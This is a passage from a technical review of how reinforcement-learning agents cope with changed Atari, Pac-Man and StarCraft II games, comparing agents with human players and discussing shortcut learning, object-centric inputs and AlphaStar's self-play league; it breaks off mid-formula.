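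The SCoBot results are little help in predicting how agents would cope with redrawn characters. The object lists came from a tool that reads the game's memory almost without error, so repainting a paddle would not have affected them. The researchers also simulated a poorer extractor that missed objects 5% of the time and misplaced them by a few pixels, and SCoBots that used the neural network instead of the tree still learned Pong about as well. But an extractor that had learned only one drawing of the paddle might make worse errors than these random ones. In Huang's Doom experiments, for example, new wall textures made the segmentation network worse at finding opponents.

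### Amidar: a memorised route

In Amidar, the player moves along the lines of a grid and earns points the first time it visits each line segment. Five enemies move along the same lines, and touching one ends the episode. The original game is deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result, and the enemies follow a fixed timetable. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a route.

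Witty, Lee and colleagues were among the earlier researchers to test this, in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They wrote Intervenidar, a copy of Amidar in which they could set the positions of the player and enemies, the layout of the lines, and which of the 88 segments were already filled. They trained an improved version of DQN on the ordinary game, then started it in situations that ordinary play could never produce.

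The researchers made small changes to the games, all before play began. For each change, they also trained a separate agent on the changed game. The last column gives that agent's total reward as a percentage of what the ordinary agent earned in the ordinary game.

| Change at the start | Reward after training with the change |
|---|---|
| One extra line segment | 94% |
| One enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
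| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| Player in a random place, away from enemies | 90% |

The ordinary agent did worst with filled segments and with random starting places. It mostly stood still, and it often met an enemy before it had completed a single segment. In one example, filling one segment cut its reward to about a tenth, although this left it with less of the board to complete. The percentages in the table show that an agent could learn to play well from both kinds of start. (The 14% for removing enemies is hard to interpret. Fewer enemies should make the game easier, so the low figure probably reflects a failure in training.)

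The two worst changes put the agent off its usual route without altering an enemy, which suggests that it depended on that route more than on any general skill at covering the board. In the ordinary game, the network's estimates of future reward were sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low. In the changed games they were consistently too high, so a developer couldn't have relied on low estimates as a warning that the agent was lost.

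The most effective remedy Witty and colleagues tried was to have an agent take 50 random actions at the start of every training episode, so that it began its own play from many different situations. Its total reward was almost twice the ordinary agent's in all the changed games. With one enemy moved along its path, its reward came close to that of the agent trained on that change. Training the ordinary agent for longer on the unchanged game slightly reduced its reward in the changed games.

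### Amidar enemies with new rules

Moving an enemy along its path leaves its habits the same. Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019), in *Toybox*, replaced those habits. Toybox is a set of rewritten Atari games, also used in Atrey and colleagues' experiments, which lets researchers pause a game, change its state and continue. Agents trained on Amidar's fixed timetable met enemies that followed one of four rules:

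- the timetable from training
- a simple pattern of diagonal movement that bounces off the edges of the board
- a random turn at every junction
- random turns until the player is in a direct line of sight, then pursuit

The researchers conclude that the agents had memorised the enemies' paths more than they had learned to avoid enemies. This was hard to see at first in the basic test, because the enemies start far from the player and an agent can score early points whatever the enemies do.

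Tosch and colleagues therefore tried starting all the enemies close to the player. To their surprise, one agent did fairly well. It was pressing the jump button, which lets the player get past enemies, at the start of the game. When the researchers disabled jumping, the agent could not steer around the enemies and died quickly under all three unfamiliar rules.

A pursuing enemy also makes Amidar harder, and the researchers didn't train agents under the new rules for comparison. Any drop in score could therefore come from the agents choosing wrong actions or from the added difficulty. The scores against the lazy enemy do separate these two causes.

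### Pac-Man: better results from training with other ghosts

In Pong, the agent that trained against the lazy enemy played far better against it than the agent that hadn't. In *Look Around!*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) report the opposite for a simplified Pac-Man, where agents that had never trained on a changed game sometimes did better in it than agents that had. The researchers call this the Indoor-Training Effect.

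The researchers built 60 versions of three games: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. In Pac-Man, the player collects food on a small grid while avoiding a ghost. The ordinary ghost picks one of its legal moves at random. The teleporting ghost does the same, except that with a probability of 20% in one version and 50% in another, it picks one of the four directions at random and jumps to a random place on the grid if a wall is in the way. This goes a little beyond a pure behaviour shift, since the ghost can now make a move that was impossible before.

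For each test game, the researchers compared "learnability agents", which had trained on that game, with "generalisation agents", which had trained on another version of it. Most of the agents stored their value estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each state. They trained for 1,000 episodes and played ten test episodes after every ten training episodes. The researchers averaged the results over 500 agents.

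Bono and colleagues found that when tested against teleporting ghosts on two Pac-Man grids, agents trained with ordinary ghosts outscored agents trained with teleporting ghosts. They graph the average rewards but don't list the values. They also found the effect in Pong, by a smaller margin, but their paper describes that test inconsistently. According to the text, the agents trained against a randomly moving paddle and were tested against one that follows the ball, but the captions describe the reverse.

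### Adding noise to the rules

Most of the evidence for the effect comes from a different kind of change. The researchers calculated the probability of every possible move from one state to another and then added random noise to it. If p is the original probability of reaching a particular next state, δ is the noise for that state, and N is the number of states in the game, the new probability is

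p′ = (N × p + δ) / (N + sum of δ over all states)

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. Before every game, the researchers drew new noise from a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the low-noise games and 0.5 in the high-noise ones. With a small positive δ, Pac-Man and the ghost may both suddenly appear in another part of the grid, which would otherwise be impossible.

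If negative results count as zero, the formula implies that an otherwise impossible jump occurs on about 4% of moves with low noise and 17% with high noise. This changes the rules of the game and not only the enemy, so it isn't a behaviour shift. In several of these games too, agents trained without noise outscored agents trained with it. The result held for two learning algorithms and two ways of choosing exploratory actions, but not in every game.

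### Why training elsewhere could help

Bono and colleagues explain the results through exploration. They measured the share of all combinations of state and action that only one of the two kinds of agent had tried. When this share was tiny, agents trained elsewhere did at least as well as those trained on the test game. Agents trained on the test game did better when they had tried many combinations that the others had missed. The correlation between this share and their lead was 0.43 in Pac-Man and 0.26 in Pong.

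These correlations are modest. The explanation accounts for the games in which training on the test game helped, but not for why agents trained elsewhere did better when both kinds of agent had explored the same combinations.

The ghost's unpredictability may be the missing part of the explanation. Each experience moves an entry in the table 5% of the way towards the latest result. If the ghost sometimes teleports, a good move can end badly by chance, which lowers its entry. With an ordinary ghost, the results of a move vary less, so 1,000 episodes may give more accurate estimates of which moves are good. Most of those moves are still good when the ghost can teleport, because no player can plan for a random jump.

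If this is right, the advantage comes from limited training. With enough exploration and a learning rate that shrinks over time, this kind of table-based learning finds the best policy for the game it trains on, so no agent trained elsewhere could beat it. Bono and colleagues report that the advantage lasted until their agents had stopped improving, but a fixed learning rate of 5% can keep the estimates noisy however long training continues.

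The small grids also limit how far the result generalizes. A ghost that wanders at random around a small grid will eventually visit most of it, so an agent trained with ordinary ghosts has probably seen the ghost nearly everywhere it can teleport to. That matters for an agent with a table, which can't apply what it learned in one state to another. In a full-sized game, many situations in the test would be new. The researchers repeated the Pac-Man experiments with DQN, training 50 agents for 10,000 episodes, and report consistent results, but they used the same kind of small grid.

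### Reconciling Pac-Man with Pong

The two findings are compatible because agents learn different things from the ordinary enemies in the two games. An ordinary Pong paddle reveals the ball's height, so an agent can do well by copying it, but this fails when the paddle stops. An ordinary ghost in Bono and colleagues' Pac-Man moves at random and doesn't reveal where the food is or which way to go. The agent has to learn to avoid the ghost because touching it is fatal, and avoiding it is still useful when it teleports.

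Their version of Pong doesn't contradict the lazy-enemy result either. The computer's paddle followed the ball with only 30% or 60% probability and otherwise moved at random, so copying it would have been a poor strategy. Amidar is closer to ordinary Pong in this respect, since its enemies move on a fixed schedule that an agent can memorise.

A developer who expects unusual enemies might therefore start training with simpler ones, provided that their movements don't give away the right action. There is stronger evidence that such giveaways cause problems than that starting with simpler enemies helps. The agent trained on ordinary Pong finished 30.7 points behind the one trained against the lazy enemy, on a scale of 42 points, and the results from the invisible enemy and the SCoBot's decision tree both suggest that the cause was reliance on the enemy's movements. The Indoor-Training Effect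 appears in some small games but not others, and its cause is still uncertain.

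## Atari games made easier: agents compared with people

Most of the changes that Blüml and colleagues made to Atari games make them easier, though a pursuing enemy makes Amidar harder. In their versions, cars stand still, enemies vanish or objects change colour. People mostly scored at least as well in these versions as in the originals, while agents mostly scored much worse.

### Why an easier game is a better test

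Many Atari games came with built-in modes and difficulty settings. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) used these to test DQN agents on versions of a game they hadn't trained on, and found that the agents generalised poorly. The games' designers had made the versions, so the researchers didn't invent the changes to suit their argument. But some of the versions are harder than the standard game, and even a good player may score lower on those.

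To check that a version meant to be easier isn't actually harder, researchers can have people learn the ordinary game and then play the changed one. If their scores hold or rise, the change hasn't made the game harder for them, so difficulty is unlikely to explain a drop in an agent's score under the same change. The drop probably comes from what the agent learned.

An agent may do worse on an easier version of a game because it learned a shortcut, memorised a route, or never learned the goal of the game. Blüml and colleagues treat these drops in performance as evidence of shortcuts, but a drop alone doesn't show which cause is responsible.

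They measure the change in performance after subtracting the score of random play, R, from the player's score, M:

change = [(M_changed − R_changed) − (M_ordinary − R_ordinary)] / |M_ordinary − R_ordinary|

In Freeway, a player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and gets a point for each crossing. When all the cars stood still, people's average score rose from 17.74 to 35.83, while a PPO agent's score fell from 31 to 7.56. Random play scored 0 in the original game and 0.53 with the cars stopped. After subtracting these random-play scores, people's score rose by about 99% and the agent's fell by about 77%.

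The formula can mislead when points change in value. In a version of Asterix where the player controls Obelix, random play earned 2,063 points, compared with 219 in the original game. People's scores rose fifteenfold, from 1,358 to 20,384, but only from about 6 to 10 times the random score. PPO's score fell by about a third, from 8,588 to 5,594, but it dropped from 39 times the random score to less than 3 times.

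### The games, the agents and the people

HackAtari, the suite that includes the lazy enemy in Pong, had about 50 variations of 16 games in 2024 and more than 224 variations of over 33 games by 2025. *JAXtari* (2026) rebuilds Atari-style games from scratch so researchers can edit the source code instead of overwriting a game's memory.

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on 17 games. They describe using five deep-learning algorithms (DQN, its relatives C51 and i-DQN, PPO, and IMPALA), but their results include a sixth, MDQN. With all six, the agents chose actions from screen pixels and trained only on the ordinary games, for 200 million frames. The paper gives the number of game variations as 30 in one place and 32 in another, and its tables list 32.

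The researchers recruited people online and assigned each person one of 15 games. Participants practised the ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for another 15, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The paper reports that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but its results section gives the number as 134. Either way, there were only about nine people per game.

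People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, and clearly worse in a new Ms. Pac-Man maze. The table gives average scores in the ordinary game and then in the changed one, for seven of the 15:

| Change | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
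| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest: no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Boxing: player's boxer is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
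| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

### Recoloured objects

Turning the player's boxer red cut the scores of all six algorithms from between 77 and 99 in ordinary Boxing to between −7 and −1, slightly below random play. Redrawing the player's own character did much less harm in KAGE-Bench, probably because the camera follows the character there. In Boxing, the player's boxer can be anywhere in the ring, so an agent that can't recognise it has little else to go on when locating it.

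In Breakout, the effect depended on which objects changed colour. PPO scored 391 in the ordinary game and 413 when all the bricks were red, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. An agent can play Breakout without telling the rows of bricks apart, but it has to find the ball and the paddle.

People saw the games in colour, however, while the agents received greyscale images. Red and green can turn into similar greys, so the red boxer may have stood out much less from the green ring than the original white boxer did. Some of the agents' loss in performance could therefore come from missing colour information. Blüml and colleagues didn't measure the contrast or show people the greyscale version.

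A colour change can also lower scores more moderately. In the smaller 2024 study, Delfosse and colleagues made all of Freeway's cars black, and PPO's score fell from 31.4 to 24.6. When PPO was trained with black cars, it scored 32.7, so the game was no harder and the greyscale images still contained enough information to play well. The first agent lost points because it responded wrongly to the black cars.

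### Cars that stand still

Several agents couldn't cross a road even when no cars moved, which is an easy task. Blüml and colleagues tested one layout in which the game moves some of the cars to set positions and another in which the cars stop at the edge of the screen. They used the first layout in the human study.

| Player | Ordinary Freeway | Stopped cars, set positions | Stopped cars, screen edge |
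|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| PPO | 31 | 7.6 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
| People | 17.7 | 35.8 | – |

IMPALA was the only algorithm that crossed about as often as people did when the cars were at set positions. It did badly when the cars were at the edge, while C51, PPO and MDQN scored higher than they did in the ordinary game. Two studies that each tested only one of these layouts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which algorithm copes better.

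The agents probably scored zero because they were waiting for stationary cars to pass. In ordinary Freeway, a car close to the chicken's path soon passes, so waiting often helps. If the car were stationary, an agent that had learned to wait for it would stand there until time ran out. This would explain why the position of the cars matters so much, but the researchers didn't check whether the agents were waiting, or for what.

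### Games in which the agent had learned another goal

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to the top of the screen to rescue her joey while monkeys throw coconuts at her. She can also earn points by punching the monkeys. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, people could walk safely to the joey, but PPO and IMPALA scored no points.

An agent trained on the changed game provides a useful check here. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on several of the variations, and also on the ordinary games, for 10 million frames each:

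| Change | PPO, ordinary game | Same agent, changed game | PPO trained on the changed game | People, ordinary game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway: cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
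| Frostbite: ice floes stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo: no enemies or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In the first six rows, agents trained on the changed game scored much better on it than the ordinary agent did, so the ordinary agent was choosing wrong actions. In Frostbite, the ordinary agent's score dropped by only 48 points, but that left it 726 points below what PPO could reach with still ice.

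In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, by contrast, PPO scored 0 even when it trained on the changed game. Without monkeys to punch in Kangaroo, an untrained agent would have to climb several floors by chance before it got any reward to learn from. Delfosse and colleagues found that fighting monkeys in the ordinary game earned 4.5 times as many points as the rescue described in the manual, so the agent trained on that game had little incentive to climb either.

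They then made the reward easier to find by starting the kangaroo on a random floor, sometimes close to the joey. Agents trained this way learned to reach the joey, so the zero scores in Kangaroo are partly due to a failure of exploration. The ordinary agent's policy was not obviously a mistake, since it maximised the available points. Seaquest has the same problem, because without enemies to shoot, the only way to score is to collect six divers and surface. PPO didn't learn to do this even when it trained on that version.

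An easier version can also help an agent explore. Delfosse and colleagues trained C51 on Freeway without frame skipping, the common technique of repeating each chosen action for several frames. The agent failed to learn because random movements almost never got the chicken across. When the cars stood still for the first 7 million steps, the agent learned that reaching the other side earns a point. The cars moved during the last 3 million steps, and the agent learned to avoid them.

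The two ways of judging difficulty give different results for one-armed Boxing. People did worse with one arm, so by the human standard the game became harder. Yet PPO scored 82.2 after training on it, so most of the ordinary agent's loss was avoidable. In Kangaroo, people found the modified game easier, but PPO couldn't learn it. Human scores measure what is easy for someone who already knows about ladders and rescues, which may differ from what is easy to learn from rewards alone.

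### How fair is the comparison?

The people in Blüml and colleagues' study had 15 minutes to play the changed game and could learn as they played, while the agents were tested zero-shot, with no further training. The paper reports people's scores for the whole period, so it doesn't show how well they did when they first played the changed game. A fairer comparison would use only people's first attempt, or let the agents train on the changed game for the same amount of time.

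Equal time probably wouldn't help the agents much, because 15 minutes at the Atari's usual 60 frames per second is only 54,000 frames, less than 0.03% of what they had trained on. The people's performance is more impressive given that the agents' 200 million frames of training would take about 39 days of continuous play.

People also received information that the agents didn't. Before playing, they saw a page that explained the aim, the scoring and the controls. People playing Freeway even learned from it that all the cars had stopped, so they didn't have to work out whether it was safe to cross. Those who knew that Kangaroo is about a rescue didn't need to reach the joey by accident to discover the aim.

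Practice could also explain higher scores. Everyone played the ordinary version first and the changed version second, and no control group played the ordinary version twice. In the 2024 study, people's Freeway score rose from 21.7 to 29.3 when only the colour of the cars changed. Black cars are no slower than coloured ones, so the gain probably came from practice or chance (some averages in that study covered only three people). Practice is less likely to explain the fivefold rise in Kangaroo.

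Some of the human baselines are also weak. In ordinary Boxing, people averaged −2.75, while random play scored 1.50, so their slight improvement with a red boxer is weak evidence of how well they adapt. The human results for the new Ms. Pac-Man maze are uncertain as well. People did better in it in 2024 and worse in 2025, and scores varied widely between players both times.

An agent can adapt to a changed game worse than people do, losing much of its score, and still outscore them. MDQN lost about two thirds of its performance in the new maze, but it still scored 1,412, more than twice the people's 674. When the shields in Space Invaders moved three pixels to the right, DQN's score fell from 4,173 to 475, which was still above the people's average of 287.

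For the human study, Blüml and colleagues deliberately picked variations in which most agents did worse and in which they expected people to hold or improve their scores. The study can therefore show that such variations exist, but not how common they are. Some agents scored higher in some of the wider set of 32 variations. For example, freezing the flying enemies in the shooting game StarGunner raised DQN's score from 59,269 to 235,031 and IMPALA's from 166,881 to 878,106, although PPO's fell from 29,288 to 4,244.

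These objections weaken the paper's broader claim that agents systematically fail at simpler tasks, because the test favoured people in several ways and the researchers chose cases where agents failed. However, they don't explain why a red paddle reduced PPO's score from 391 to 4.

Blüml and colleagues also warn that as the suite becomes popular, developers may tune agents to its particular variations. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already uses HackAtari to test agents trained on 13 ordinary games. Such tests are useful only as long as the variations stay out of training.

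### Which algorithm lost least

IMPALA coped best among the pixel policies. It runs many copies of a game in parallel and sends their experience to a central learner, which corrects for any experience gathered with slightly outdated policies. IMPALA's performance still fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games in the human study, but its average over the wider set of variations stayed above that of expert human players.

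These two results are compatible because IMPALA started far ahead in some games. Its Breakout score fell by about three quarters, from 303 to 76, but was still above the expert reference score of 30.5. The average is also an interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so games in which IMPALA scored 0 lowered it less than they would have lowered an ordinary average.

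The count of 10 includes a doubtful case, Bowling with only the top two pins. IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but this counts as a loss because random play scored 90 in that version. The researchers also list 63 for random play in ordinary Bowling, although the usual reference value is 23, so their baselines for this game may contain an error.

IMPALA coped especially well when objects changed places. When the two boxers swapped positions, it scored 94, the same as before, while C51's score fell from 77 to −16. In Fishing Derby, where two players compete to catch fish, the researchers swapped the fish between the two sides. IMPALA's score fell only from 34 to 27 and i-DQN's from 32 to 20, but the other four algorithms scored between −84 and −98.

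It isn't clear what gave IMPALA this advantage. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its correction for outdated policies, parallel data collection and smoother updates may have helped. They also write that IMPALA was the only algorithm with a larger network, which could matter just as much. But an appendix to the paper describes PPO as using an IMPALA-style network too. To isolate the effect of the algorithm, researchers would have to train all the algorithms with the same network and data.

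More runs would also help, since agents trained with the same algorithm can learn different cues. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms. After every million training steps, it tests them with recoloured bricks and a recoloured score display, and it relates their robustness to the objects they attend to.

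### Hiding the background

An alternative to changing the algorithm is to change what the agent sees. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, propose a method called OCCAM, which is short for Object-Centric Attention via Masking. It works as follows:

1. An object detector draws a box around each object on the screen.
2. The program blanks out everything outside the boxes.
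3. A convolutional network receives the last four masked images and chooses an action, as in an ordinary pixel policy.

OCCAM produces an object-centric representation that keeps the layout of the screen. Its four forms differ in how much information they keep about each object. Object masks keep each object's original appearance inside its bounding box. Binary masks turn every box white, leaving only its position and size. Class masks give each type of object its own shade, such as one for all cars. Planes put each type in a separate black-and-white image.

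The researchers trained PPO agents with each form for 40 million frames. For comparison, they trained one agent on ordinary greyscale images and another on a plain list of the objects' properties. The table gives scores in the ordinary game and then in the changed one:

| Input | Boxing: red and blue boxers | Breakout: red paddle and ball | Freeway: black cars | Freeway: cars stand still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
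| Greyscale image | 96.3 → −2.4 | 290 → 52 | 31.8 → 23.1 | 31.8 → 7.3 |
| Object masks | 97.1 → 76.8 | 324 → 171 | 33.1 → 22.4 | 33.1 → 0 |
| Binary masks | 98.6 → 96.2 | 360 → 349 | 33.0 → 33.4 | 33.0 → 0 |
| Class masks | 97.4 → 96.9 | 271 → 289 | 32.4 → 32.6 | 32.4 → 5.1 |
| Planes | 99.1 → 98.5 | 380 → 374 | 33.2 → 33.3 | 33.2 → 7.8 |
| List of properties | 100 → 100 | 49 → 47 | 30.4 → 30.3 | 30.4 → 0 |

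Hiding the background was not enough to protect agents against colour changes. Object masks helped a great deal in Boxing, but when the cars were black, agents using masks lost slightly more performance than agents using the greyscale image. Agents whose inputs discarded the objects' own colours were almost unaffected in all three games.

This invariance is largely built in, because the white box stays white when the car turns black, so the network receives nearly the same input. As with SCoBots, though, the object positions came from the game's memory, and a detector that worked from the screen might miss the black cars.

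Agents using these representations can also fail when a character becomes a different kind of object. In one Amidar variation, all the enemies become pigs, while the rules stay the same. The agent with binary masks scored 520 before the change and 531 after, but the agent with planes fell from 526 to 108. This is probably because pigs have their own plane, which was rarely or never used during training, while the plane for the usual enemies was suddenly empty. The description of the screen was still accurate, but the agent had never learned to use it in that form. A developer who replaces one monster with another might be safer labelling both "enemy" than giving each its own label, provided that they behave alike.

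### What masking can't fix

The masks helped little when the cars stood still, as the last column of the table shows. No input led to a score above 8, because seeing the cars accurately doesn't stop an agent from waiting for them. The masks did reduce the dependence on the enemy's paddle in Pong. Agents using masks scored between 8 and 20 against the lazy enemy, compared with −4 for those using the greyscale image. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues attribute this to the network's bias toward nearby objects, since the ball touches the agent's paddle and the enemy doesn't.

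Hiding the background sometimes made agents cope worse with changes to a game. In River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and crashes on touching the bank. The masks remove the river from the image, yet agents with masks scored about 8,000 in the ordinary game, as did the agent with the full image. The agents with masks had evidently learned the river's course without seeing it. When the researchers made the river straight, the full-image agent's score fell from 7,849 to 6,689, while the scores of agents with masks fell to between 2,705 and 2,932.

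The walls in Ms. Pac-Man disappear in the same way. Agents with masks scored between 4,549 and 7,188 in the maze they had trained on and at most 435 in the second maze. They couldn't see the new walls, so even an agent with a good general strategy for mazes would have struggled. The agent with the full image could see the walls, but its score still fell from 3,174 to 168. It had trained on only one maze, so it didn't need to learn how walls in general affect movement.

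SCoBots, which choose actions based on named objects and relations, had the smallest overall loss in Blüml and colleagues' comparison, at about 20%. Their performance fell by less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. They scored 41 in both versions of Freeway with stopped cars, compared with 30 in the ordinary game. Rules about distances and speeds may have carried over to stationary cars better than patterns of pixels did.

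SCoBots also started from lower scores in several games. In Breakout, they scored 21 both in the ordinary game and when the paddle and ball turned red, but PPO scored 391 in the ordinary game, and an agent with planes scored 371 before the change and 390 after it. In the games that SCoBots did play well, changes to the gameplay could still lower their scores drastically. Stopping the ice from moving cut their Frostbite score from 1,931 to 70, and a new maze cut their Ms. Pac-Man score from 3,620 to 90. In Kangaroo without enemies, they scored 0, like the other object-centric agents.

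## StarCraft: opponents that use other strategies

The lazy paddle in Pong and the stopped cars in Freeway are less of an obstacle than the originals. In StarCraft II, researchers have instead replaced one opponent with others that also try to win but use different tactics. StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and raise armies.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), usually called SMAC, leaves out StarCraft's economy and keeps the battles between small groups of units. In the setup that *SMACv2* (2022) describes, a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side. Each agent sees only a limited area and can't send messages to the others. The agents receive numbers such as distances and health, not images, so visual changes don't affect them. The measure of success is the team's win rate.

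### An enemy with a single order

The opposing team follows a very short script. According to *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the map file orders every enemy unit to attack towards the learned team's starting point, picking targets that come within sight on the way. *SMAClite* (2023) reports a test of whether StarCraft's built-in AI adds anything to this order. When the difficulty level was changed while a team of random players fought the enemy, the rewards stayed the same to at least ten decimal places. The paper concludes that the single order in the map file never changes during a battle.

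Some narrow tactics work well against this script. Deng and colleagues found that enemy units sometimes reach their destination without noticing anyone and get stuck there. Teams learned to hide at first and then kill these units one by one, which works only against an enemy that stops searching. Memorised play, like the memorised routes in Amidar, may also work. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier finding that teams did about as well when each unit received only its own identity number and the time step.

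The teams in that finding used two common algorithms. QMIX combines the value estimates of individual units into one estimate for the team, and MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams.

### Two scripts that require opposite moves

Deng and colleagues first tried a small change in a battle of 10 marines against 11. One script made the enemy shoot at the nearest marine, and another made it shoot at the weakest. QMIX and MAPPO both learned to win almost every battle against either script alone within 2 million steps. When the enemy used one of the two scripts at random in each battle, they won only 36.9% and 39.4% of battles after the same amount of training.

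A wounded marine should respond differently to the two scripts. If the enemy shoots at whoever is nearest, the wounded marine should step back so that a healthy one takes the fire. If the enemy targets the weakest, the wounded marine should draw fire while the others shoot. A team that doesn't yet know which script it faces has to watch the enemy before choosing a response, and it takes damage in the meantime.

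### Win rates before and after the change

For the full SMAC-Hard benchmark, Deng and colleagues had large language models write new enemy scripts. One model planned tactics for both sides, others turned the plans into code, and another reviewed simulated battles and suggested improvements. In each battle the enemy uses a randomly chosen script. These are the win rates averaged over all 23 battle scenarios:

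| Trained against | Tested against | Training steps | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default script | Default script | 2 million | 78% | 76% |
| Mixed scripts | Mixed scripts | 2 million | 38% | 42% |
| Mixed scripts | Mixed scripts | 10 million | 58% | 57% |
| Default script | Mixed scripts | 10 million | 12% | 11% |

The last row is a zero-shot evaluation. The row above it gives a standard for comparison, since it shows what the same algorithms could achieve against the mixed scripts with the same amount of training. By that standard, most of the drop comes from wrong actions and a smaller part from harder opponents. The averages hide large differences between scenarios, as these results for QMIX show:

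| Battle | Default script, 2 million steps | Trained on default, tested on mixed | Trained and tested on mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines against 3 | 98% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 95% | 0% | 68% |
| 25 marines against 25 | 98% | 0% | 78% |
| 3 stalkers against 3 zealots | 99% | 34% | 99% |
| 3 stalkers against 4 zealots | 99% | 75% | 79% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 78% | 53% | 34% |
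| 2 marines against 1 zealot | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Zealots fight at close range, while stalkers shoot and move faster. The stalkers' best tactic is kiting, which means shooting, running out of reach and shooting again. Deng and colleagues suggest that three stalkers can beat three zealots under the default script just by attacking, so training doesn't force them to learn kiting. Against more zealots they have to kite, and kiting still works when the script changes. This pattern held for MAPPO, whose win rate under the mixed scripts rose from 41% against three zealots to 54% against five, but not for HAPPO, a related algorithm, whose win rate fell from 37% to zero.

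Against five zealots, QMIX teams trained on the default script did better under the mixed scripts than those trained on the mixed scripts. This resembles the Indoor-Training Effect in Pac-Man. MAPPO showed the reverse, with 54% for the team trained on the default script and 94% for the one trained on the mixed scripts.

The result in the last row has a different cause. Under the default script, the zealot turns on whichever marine is shooting, so the two marines can take turns shooting to keep it running back and forth. Under the new scripts, it chases one marine throughout, so that marine has to keep running without a mistake while the other shoots. None of the five algorithms that Deng and colleagues trained learned to do this.

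In 12 of the 23 scenarios, all four algorithms in the zero-shot evaluation had a win rate of exactly zero, which is suspiciously uniform. SMAC-Hard also changes the software so that a program can control both armies, and Deng and colleagues don't report testing the default script in the new software. Some of the drop may therefore be unrelated to tactics.

### Why self-play can go in circles

Adding more scripted opponents helps only if someone thinks of the strategies to script. Self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, produces new opponents automatically. But it has a weakness, which DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors.

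Suppose the first version of an agent always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. If each later version trains only against the one before it, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each version beats the previous one every time, so training seems to be going well, even though the third version loses to the first and the fourth is the same as the first.

Training against all earlier versions avoids this. After rock and paper, the next version faces an even mixture of the two. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, paper scores 0.5 on average, scissors 0 and rock −0.5, so the agent stays with paper. It switches to scissors only once paper makes up more than two thirds of the past versions. As training continues, the mixture of all versions approaches one third of each move, which no opponent can beat on average.

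### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays the full game of StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league of agents with different jobs:

1. Every agent starts as a copy of a network that learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. As training proceeds, the league regularly saves frozen copies of the agents, which stay available as opponents.
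2. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, try to beat everyone. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% are against players they have forgotten how to beat and past main exploiters.
3. Three main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents. If one wins less than 20% of its games, it spends half its time on older copies of the main agents instead. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a copy and resets the exploiter to the imitation network.
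4. Six league exploiters play against all the frozen players, looking for strategies that nobody in the league can beat. They are sometimes reset too.

An exploiter's strategy doesn't need to be good in general. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who practise one strategy to expose a player's flaws.

The matchmaking favours opponents that the agent loses to. If agent A beats player B with probability x, the chance of choosing B is proportional to

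(1 − x)^p

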